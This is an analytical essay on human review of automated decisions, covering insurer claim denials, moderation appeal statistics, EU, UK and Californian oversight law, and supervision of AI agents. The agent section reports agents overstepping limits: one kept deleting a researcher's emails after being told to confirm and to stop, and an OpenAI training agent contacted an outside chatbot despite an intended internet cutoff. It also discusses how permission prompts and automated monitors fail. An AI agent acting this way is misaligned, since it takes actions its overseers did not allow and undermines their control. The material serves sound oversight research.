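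The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. By September 2026 the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that Humana, another NaviHealth client, faces a similar class action. The reported targets are good evidence of pressure on staff, but they don't show how many patients lost care they needed, because some of the forecasts will have been right.

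### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

At Cigna, another large American insurer, software compared each claim with a list of diagnoses that justified the treatment. If the diagnosis didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor. A guest on PBS said these doctors could reject 50 claims at a time without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied roughly 60,000 in one month.

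At that pace, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. That pace is an average, and a doctor might glance at a list for a minute and then reject 50 claims at once. A doctor who never opens a file can't find facts that would justify an exception, so the doctors' power to override the software was of little use.

Cigna replied that the system, called PxDx, lets it pay claims quickly and leaves medical directors time for more complex reviews. That is a reasonable aim. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file may not change the decision. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment, and the company could say openly that software rejected the claim. A lawsuit over PxDx was still ongoing in September 2026.

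Cigna also measured its doctors' speed in other reviews. Debby Day, a former medical director, told ProPublica that a monthly dashboard let more than 70 doctors compare how many cases each had handled. She and two other former directors took it to mean that Cigna valued speed. Cigna said it expects "thorough, objective, independent and accurate reviews" and does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation to deny. A count of finished cases doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were, and doctors who rubber-stamp recommendations can finish more cases in the same time.

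### Why a high reversal rate proves little

The most quoted number in the UnitedHealth case, a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint, which says that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, which would make 90% far too high an estimate for the rest. It could also be too low, because the people with the strongest cases may have been too ill to appeal.

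A reversal is also an imperfect sign that the original decision was wrong. A patient may send in new records, or an insurer may find it cheaper to pay than to argue. One patient's lawyer told KFF Health News that the patient had lost two appeals before the insurer agreed to pay, just as the hearing on the third was about to begin. Either the two earlier decisions were wrong or the insurer gave up on a case it might have won.

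Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more reliable because more people appealed. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that over 80% of those appeals succeeded. Roughly 10% of all denials were therefore reversed. The true share of wrong denials could be much higher, but is unlikely to be much lower unless insurers reversed many denials as concessions or because of new evidence.

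Social media companies tend to use the opposite calculation. As evidence of its accuracy, TikTok (2026) reported that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it removed 184.0 million videos and reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8%, according to figures in IT-Online. This measure counts every removal that nobody successfully challenged as correct. TikTok also says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", but the phrase, quoted by Social Media Today, does not specify who confirmed them or how.

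The two calculations give very different results for Facebook in Europe. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, which is 35% of the complaints but only about 3% of the removals. The match is approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. Neither percentage is an error rate, and Meta warns that "not all errors are restored". Across all platforms, companies had reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions by February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

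Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users took to this independent body between April 2025 and March 2026. When the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of all cases and in 52% of those about removed posts. It disagreed with 45% of removals for hate speech, whereas when users complained to Facebook about removals for hateful conduct, Facebook restored only 12% of the posts. Facebook's own reviewers may be too ready to confirm the first decision, but the 45% is based on 77 cases from several platforms, brought by people determined enough to find the Centre.

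The Centre also made 7,378 default decisions in users' favor because the platform had not supplied the content, and it sensibly reports these separately. Including them would raise its disagreement rate from 59% to 88%, even though the Centre never examined the content in those cases.

A random audit that includes decisions nobody appealed would give a better estimate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes one, in which people label a sample of enforcement actions. The result is more useful when the company reports errors as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram was removed incorrectly, but that figure is small mainly because most posts are harmless. If a platform removed 80 of every 10,000 posts and 8 of those removals were mistakes, it could make the same claim even though one removal in ten was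 wrong.

### Repairing the score

When Meta measures precision, it may have two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement. An employer could likewise have a third person settle disagreements between a moderator and an auditor before they count against the moderator. The third person should not know which answer came from the moderator, the auditor or a model. This need not take long. If a moderator disagrees with the reference on 5 of 100 audited items and each takes three minutes to settle, the total is 15 minutes.

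When the model supplies the reference answers, settling disagreements would raise the perfect moderator in the earlier example from 95% to 100%. The copier would still score 100%, because she never disagrees with the model. The third person therefore also has to check some items on which everyone agreed, ideally without seeing any earlier answer. He also needs the evidence to judge them. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could decide fewer than 150 based on the content, because platforms seldom sent it.

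An employer could go further and give workers credit for justified overrides. If each right override earned one point and each wrong one lost a point, the perfect moderator would earn 50 points and one who copied the AI would earn none. By the earlier break-even rule, if restoring a terrorist recruitment video is four times as bad as leaving an innocent one down, the employer should deduct four points for a wrong restoration. A bonus could still tempt people to look for disagreements, and in a small audit a few lucky guesses might earn it.

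NaviHealth could credit a case manager by leaving justified extra days out of the target. If a patient fell on day 15 and an outside clinician who had not seen the forecast agreed that she needed another week, that week would not count as a miss. NaviHealth could not rely on appeals to identify such cases, because almost nobody appeals.

Protected time matters most where staff have no time to look at the case. Giving each of Cigna's 300,000 denials a full minute would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna could reduce that by letting the software approve more claims without a doctor. A fixed minimum per case would be a clumsy safeguard, because a doctor could open the file and wait without reading it. A moderator could instead have 40 minutes in each shift that don't count toward her speed, enough for eight five-minute checks on the items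 she finds hardest. But if her quality score still counts the model's answer as correct, she will lose points for reporting the errors she finds.

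## What the law requires of a person who can override

Most laws on human review exist to protect the person the decision is about, so they offer little direct help to a content moderator who loses quality points for correcting a model's mistakes. They place duties on her employer, and she benefits only when the employer can't meet them without giving her what she needs. European, British and American lawmakers have often required reviewers to have the power to change a result and the competence to judge it. They have rarely addressed how much time reviewers have, and hardly ever what happens to a reviewer whose employer dislikes her decisions.

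### Power and competence

The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's role in the most detail. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing, border control and public benefits. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, although warnings about that bias seem to prevent only some errors.

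These requirements apply to the product, so a supplier could meet them with an override button that its customer's staff have no permission to press. Permission has to come from the organization using the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, that organization must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The Polish job-center managers who banned changes to the computed profile would have broken a rule like this. But Article 26 leaves employers free to organize their own resources and sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. Corrêa and colleagues criticize the Act for lacking provisions on organizational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

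The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. Two people comparing the same photos may both repeat the software's mistake. A separate rule forbids police to rely solely on a match from recorded footage for any decision with adverse legal effects. That rule will be more useful to someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a wrong match.

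None of these oversight rules applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The rules now apply from:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, benefits and policing
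- August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices
- August 2, 2030, for older systems intended for public authorities, a deadline the original Act had already set

The rules cover other older systems only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A private employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could keep using it without ever meeting the oversight requirements.

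The same regulation weakened a staff-training duty that was already in force. Employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short online course might satisfy this duty, which authorities have been able to enforce since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. More helpfully for reviewers, the Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26, and it could use them to explain when a workload is too heavy for effective oversight.

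American federal agencies already have comparable duties under M-25-21, the April 2025 White House memo that Homeland Security relied on when it exempted dozens of tools. Agencies had a year to provide training and suitable human oversight for high-impact AI. They decide what is suitable, and someone wrongly flagged by a tool could not normally enforce the memo in court.

### When a signature does not count

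Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

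An organization can stay outside Article 22 by having an employee make the decision, so it matters what counts as the employee's own decision. If clicking "approve" were enough, the right would protect people very little, as Green pointed out about similar policies. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Courts don't have to follow these guidelines. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in an organization's governance.

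The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not be required to.

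A score therefore stays within Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision, if she nearly always follows the score. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and it is less clear how the ruling applies when a single organization produces the score and makes the decision.

How often staff follow an AI output is a crude test of whether they are reviewing it carefully, because a careful reviewer of an accurate tool will seldom disagree with it. An authority would learn more from records of which files a reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and which errors she caught.

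Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under rules in force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. If a decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organization to tell the person about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

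The British rules give organizations less reason to pretend that a person is deciding. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful with these safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A company whose reviewer adds nothing could remove that reviewer, admit that software makes the decisions, and spend the money on fewer but proper reviews for people who object. This would help those people, but many others with a good case never object.

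In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that merely placing a person somewhere in an automated process does not amount to "meaningful human involvement" (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. An employer would find that hard to show if staff always see the output first. Having staff record their own judgment before seeing it would be better evidence.

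Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have. The committee recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body, but the government does not have to accept these recommendations.

### What the reviewer has to look at

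A reviewer with full authority can still approve a wrong output because she never opened the file. English law has partly addressed this problem since 1976, with a test that was later applied to software. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, had abandoned plans to end selection at its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry them out. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

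This duty to inquire applies to public bodies whether or not a decision is automated. If a British benefits office told its staff to ignore payslips in the file, as Australian officials did under Robodebt, a court would probably find that it had failed to make reasonable inquiries. But judges generally let the official decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if her choice was irrational. The duty doesn't apply to private insurers or employers.

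California has set more specific duties for two kinds of private decision. Under its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time, but nobody could consider all that in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim. It covers insurers that California regulates, whereas the Medicare Advantage plans that used NaviHealth's forecasts come mainly under federal law.

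California's second law, SB 947 or the No Robo Bosses Act, covers employers who use software to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. This account comes from SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

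SB 947 would reverse the usual burden by requiring a supervisor to find evidence before the company could act on a warning from its system. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors", while the company said supervisors could override it. A busy supervisor could therefore let a warning stand by doing nothing. In the earlier blame model, the bill's requirement raises the effort of following an output, which makes it easier to justify rejecting one.

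Much will depend on the word "primarily", because an employer could claim that the software only informed a manager's decision, as Homeland Security does when it classifies its tools. The penalty is also small, at up to $500 per violation. A company that fired 300 people without corroboration would owe at most $150,000 if each firing counted as one violation. Workers can't sue under the Act, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it.

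The EU's Digital Services Act is vaguer about what a reviewer must examine. When users complain about a removed post or a suspended account, Article 20 requires the platform to handle the complaint diligently. Decisions must be made "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. A strict regulator might read this as requiring someone to read each complaint. A platform could answer that a qualified employee supervises the software that decides complaints. The rule applies only to complaints, so it doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision to remove a post or suspend an account.

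### Protection from reprisal

None of these European or British rules clearly protects a reviewer from an employer who thinks she overrides too often. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a nurse who rejects a false alert isn't reporting a breach. SB 947 bans retaliation, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output.

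The EU's Platform Work Directive protects the reviewer. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organize people's work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which describes how such companies use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them.

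Suppose a delivery platform's software flags a courier for fraud and recommends closing his account, and an employee reviews the case. Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the platform to have enough staff for effective oversight. The reviewer must have the competence, training and authority she needs, "including for overriding automated decisions". The platform may not dismiss her, discipline her or otherwise treat her badly for doing this job. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

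The directive applies to decisions that software has "taken or supported", so a platform can't avoid it by having a person sign off on them. To address faults that affect many people, it also requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated someone's rights, the platform must prevent a recurrence, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Colleen Taylor's complaints about Robodebt created no comparable obligation to fix or stop that system.

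The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. But if the suspension violates his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision, so the correction can be due before the answer is. A courier whose account closes on March 1 and who asks for a review on March 10 might not get an answer until March 24, nine days after the platform should have corrected any violation.

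How much the reviewer's protection helps will depend on how employers and courts interpret it. In the blame model, it lowers A, the blame she expects for a wrong override. But it also covers her when she approves outputs, since approving is one of her functions. If a platform responded by never criticizing reviewers, approving everything would be her easiest course. The requirement to have enough staff therefore matters, because it makes rejecting an output less of a burden. A platform could presumably still discipline a reviewer who never opened a file, because she would not be doing her job.

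The reviewer may also have trouble proving why she lost her job. If a courier can show facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. The directive has no such rule for the reviewer. Her employer could say that she was too slow, which would be easy to believe because careful checking takes time. Countries may go beyond the directive's minimum, so a national law could extend the courier's rule to her.

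The protection is also narrow. It covers only people whom a platform has put in charge of oversight, and only for decisions about those who work through the platform. It does not cover nurses, police officers, benefits caseworkers, or content moderators who decide about users' posts.

### Most countries missed the deadline

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four of the 27 did so in time. Haász (2026) lists them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania.

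About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws that gave platform workers an employment status. Germany's government had not published a draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked it for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

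The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. A reviewer for a food-delivery company in Tallinn should now have protection when she reinstates a courier, while her colleague in the same job in Berlin has to rely on ordinary German employment law. Once a country has passed its law, the top fine for breaking the oversight rules is the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

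### Four hundred approvals a day

A reviewer who receives 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day has an average of 63 seconds for each. If she approves them all, and the software is wrong 2% of the time with independent errors, she will probably approve about eight mistakes. The chance that she approves none is about one in 3,200.

Whether her work would satisfy the law depends on where she works and what she approves. No court or regulator has ruled on this exact case, so the answers below are predictions. They assume that each rule applies to her employer and is in force.

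| Rule | Is the review inadequate? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, closing accounts | Almost certainly | One person is not enough staff |
| California SB 947, disciplining workers | Almost certainly | She has no time to corroborate the output |
| California SB 1120, denying care | Very likely | She can't consider each patient's history |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably | Her approval looks like a token gesture |
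| UK Articles 22A and 22C | Probably | Her involvement is not meaningful |
| Tameside duty | Depends on the file | She may have skipped facts she needed |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Possibly | She may lack the necessary support |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Uncertain | "Supervision" may not mean reading each one |
| Memo M-25-21 | Uncertain | The agency decides what oversight is suitable |

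The consequences differ too. Under SB 947, the employer could not use an output that nobody had corroborated. Under the GDPR, it would have to show that it was allowed to automate the decision. A British employer could often keep the process unchanged if it admitted that the decisions were automated and offered the Article 22C safeguards. The joint committee would presumably also call the review inadequate, but its findings are not binding.

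Whether a reviewer has enough time depends on the task as well as the number of approvals. Sixty-three seconds may be plenty to compare an extracted address with the one on a warrant, but five minutes would be quick for reading a work history and telephoning an employer. At five minutes each, 400 cases would take more than 33 hours, so the organization would need five reviewers instead of one.

An employer could defend the faster pace by planting known errors among the recommendations. A reviewer who caught nine out of ten at 63 seconds each would have strong evidence that her review was real. None of these rules expressly requires an employer to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. The test would cost little, and a court would learn much more from it than from a policy stating that staff have authority to override.

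Suppose the reviewer decides for herself that the pace is too fast. She spends five minutes on each case, finishes 84 in a day, and receives a warning for low productivity. If she reviews account closures for a platform in Italy, she can argue that the warning punishes her for doing her job as the directive requires. If she works in a benefits office, the AI Act may eventually oblige her employer to support her, but it gives her no specific protection against the warning. She would have to challenge it under ordinary employment law, and her employer could point to colleagues who approve 400 a day.

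## Overseeing AI agents inside organizations

Even a reviewer who gets 400 AI recommendations a day sees each one before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may send a payment or delete a file before anyone can object, so the person overseeing it needs the power to interrupt it, shut it down, or reverse what it has done, though some actions can't be reversed. She can also refuse an action beforehand, but only if the agent has to wait for her approval.

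A person can have the authority to overrule an AI agent but no working way to stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that her $300 chair arrived broken. The shop requires a worker's approval for any refund over $200. These are the points at which its staff could step in:

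| What the agent does | What a person can do | Who | How long she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the order and the customer's photos | Interrupt and correct it | Customer service worker | A minute or two |
| Proposes a $300 refund | Refuse | Customer service worker | As long as she needs, because the agent waits |
| Sends the payment | Reverse it | Finance clerk | Until payments leave for the bank at 6 p.m. |
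| Emails the customer | Only send a correction | Customer service worker | No time at all |
| Tells the warehouse to scrap the returned chair | Cancel the instruction | Warehouse worker | Until someone breaks up the chair |
| Repeats a mistake in case after case | Shut the agent down | Anyone on the shift | Seconds |

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways to involve a person in an agent's decisions. A fixed rule can require approval, like the shop's $200 limit. The agent can ask for help, perhaps because the photos are blurry. Or the software that coordinates the agents can call for a review when it detects something unusual, such as a sudden rise in spending. The shop probably needs all three, because the limit misses small errors, the agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognized, and an unusual pattern shows up only after several payments have gone out.

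Checking one action at a time can also miss a problem. If the agent issues two $150 refunds for different parts of the damage to the chair, neither payment reaches the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. The worker's screen should therefore show what the agent has already paid on an order, and the limit should apply to the total.

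An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. Suppose it misreads a new policy and starts refunding everyone who asks, at an average of $80 every 20 seconds. If the worker who notices needs 40 minutes to find a manager, the agent will send another 120 refunds, worth $9,600. If she can stop it herself within a minute, it will send three, worth $240. The finance clerk may recover some of the money before 6 p.m., but the customers will already have emails promising it to them.

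### People approve nearly everything

Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

As with drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked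 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real engineers would. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it has since made the default for most users. But even if real engineers were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

Having the testers as a second line of defense would have added almost no protection. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

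People pay more attention to some of an agent's requests for approval than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those users will have changed their minds or wanted something slightly different, so the figure doesn't measure how well users catch errors. But a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and a user can compare it with what she wanted, while a request to run a single command comes in the middle of the work and may mean little to her on its own.

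Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an automated check. The third group set separate rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

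The people who set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of excessive actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated check. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

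Their reluctance to choose "never" was reasonable. Three of the four categories mixed actions the user needed with actions that went too far, so a ban on deleting would also have blocked deletions she had asked for. Narrower rules might work better, such as "never delete anything older than a month". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests letting users rule out a whole approach as well as refuse a single action. It also warns that someone who approves the same thing repeatedly may be tired, so software shouldn't treat her approvals as a lasting preference.

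### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among people with around 750 sessions, that rose to more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more. They cut the agent off in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

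Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the approvals themselves may explain part of the difference in how often users interrupt the agent. Someone who has to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it.

Users don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users supervise agents differently from less experienced ones, but it is unclear whether they supervise them better, because nobody measured how many of the agent's mistakes each group caught.

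The agent can share some of this work by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps with the furniture shop's blurry photos, but it gives no protection when the agent is confident and wrong.

### Twice the output, half the comments

Output targets put pressure on people who check agents' work, much as they do on caseworkers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests the company accepted. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

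The data cover 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved the extra ones without comment. Automated reviews filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

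The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviews may have been a good substitute for human reviews, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. The damage may also take another form, since He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't capture many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Even at a constant error rate, the total number of errors rises when output doubles.

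The target did not capture any of this because it measured the number of accepted changes, not how carefully anyone had read them, much like the dashboard that counted how many cases Cigna's doctors had finished. But there is no sign that developers knowingly approved errors, as some officials did under Robodebt, so the comparison with frontline work is limited. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes need no human review, which would at least let a company see which parts of its product nobody has read.

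### A stop that took two and a half hours

On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although the company had meant to cut it off from the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped only after two and a half hours. The timeline comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

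OpenAI had already described its rule for serious alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). After a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company would bring in its safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert fell under this rule, the pause came more than an hour late. The published timeline doesn't give the reason, so we can't tell whether anyone hesitated for fear of blame.

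In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its safeguards from training to public release. A companion page, *Control Room*, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, or if the system itself fails. The system covers OpenAI's own research, so the furniture shop would need its own way to halt an agent. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop, so if a company spends two hours arguing about whether to halt an agent, the agent keeps running for those two hours.

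In the blame model, someone who stops an agent by mistake can expect a lot of blame, because everyone waiting for its work will notice. If stopping it was right, the damage never happens, and there may be no evidence that it would have. OpenAI says that its tighter security this summer came at "great cost and delays" to its research, and a company less worried about the risks might resent an employee who caused such delays. Nobody seems to have measured how often fear of blame keeps staff from stopping an agent.

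OpenAI's 30-minute rule reduces the problem by making a pause the default. The team has to find evidence for continuing, and an employee who pauses can cite the rule, much as Kentucky's judges could cite the legislature when they released someone.

### Junior reviewers and fading knowledge

Organizations may be tempted to have junior staff approve an AI agent's actions because the work looks simple. There is only indirect evidence on how well they do it. In Yan's experiment, people without software backgrounds who judged every action still let through about 40% of those that went too far, but the experiment had no expert group for comparison. A new employee who has seen few ordinary refunds may not notice an odd one. Or she may recognize the problem but not dare to stop an agent that a senior colleague set up, just as Adam Hart had no authority to withhold the fluids from his patient.

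People who stop reading an agent's work may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024. Their comment rate was 36% of the overall early 2024 rate on changes made with AI, and 46% of it on changes with no detectable use of AI.

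Fewer comments suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, although the code may have improved or reviewers may be discussing it elsewhere. Comment counts don't measure skill, and as with the colonoscopy studies, it is unclear how much ability people are losing. An organization could find out by occasionally asking a reviewer to explain, without the agent's help, how a recent change works or why a customer received a refund.

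### Where agents are easier to oversee

If a benefits office wrongly stops a woman's payments and she loses her home, repaying the money later will not undo the eviction. Many agent actions are easier to correct. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that used Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible, and that 73% had a human involved in some way.

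These estimates need some caution because Claude classified the actions one at a time, and almost half of them were software work, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. Small shares also add up over many actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and these are spread evenly, an agent that takes 200 actions has about an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

An organization can also keep a record of everything an agent did and run the task again. The furniture shop could put yesterday's 500 refund requests through a new version of its agent without issuing any refunds, then compare the results. A team of caseworkers couldn't decide 500 old cases again as if they had never seen them.

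Replaying a task can also help show whether a stop was justified. If a worker stops the refund agent, the shop can restart the same task in a test copy and see what the agent does next. This isn't proof, because the agent may behave differently the second time and the real customer won't be there to answer its emails. But it is better evidence than a bail judge can get, since the judge can't find out whether a detention was justified.

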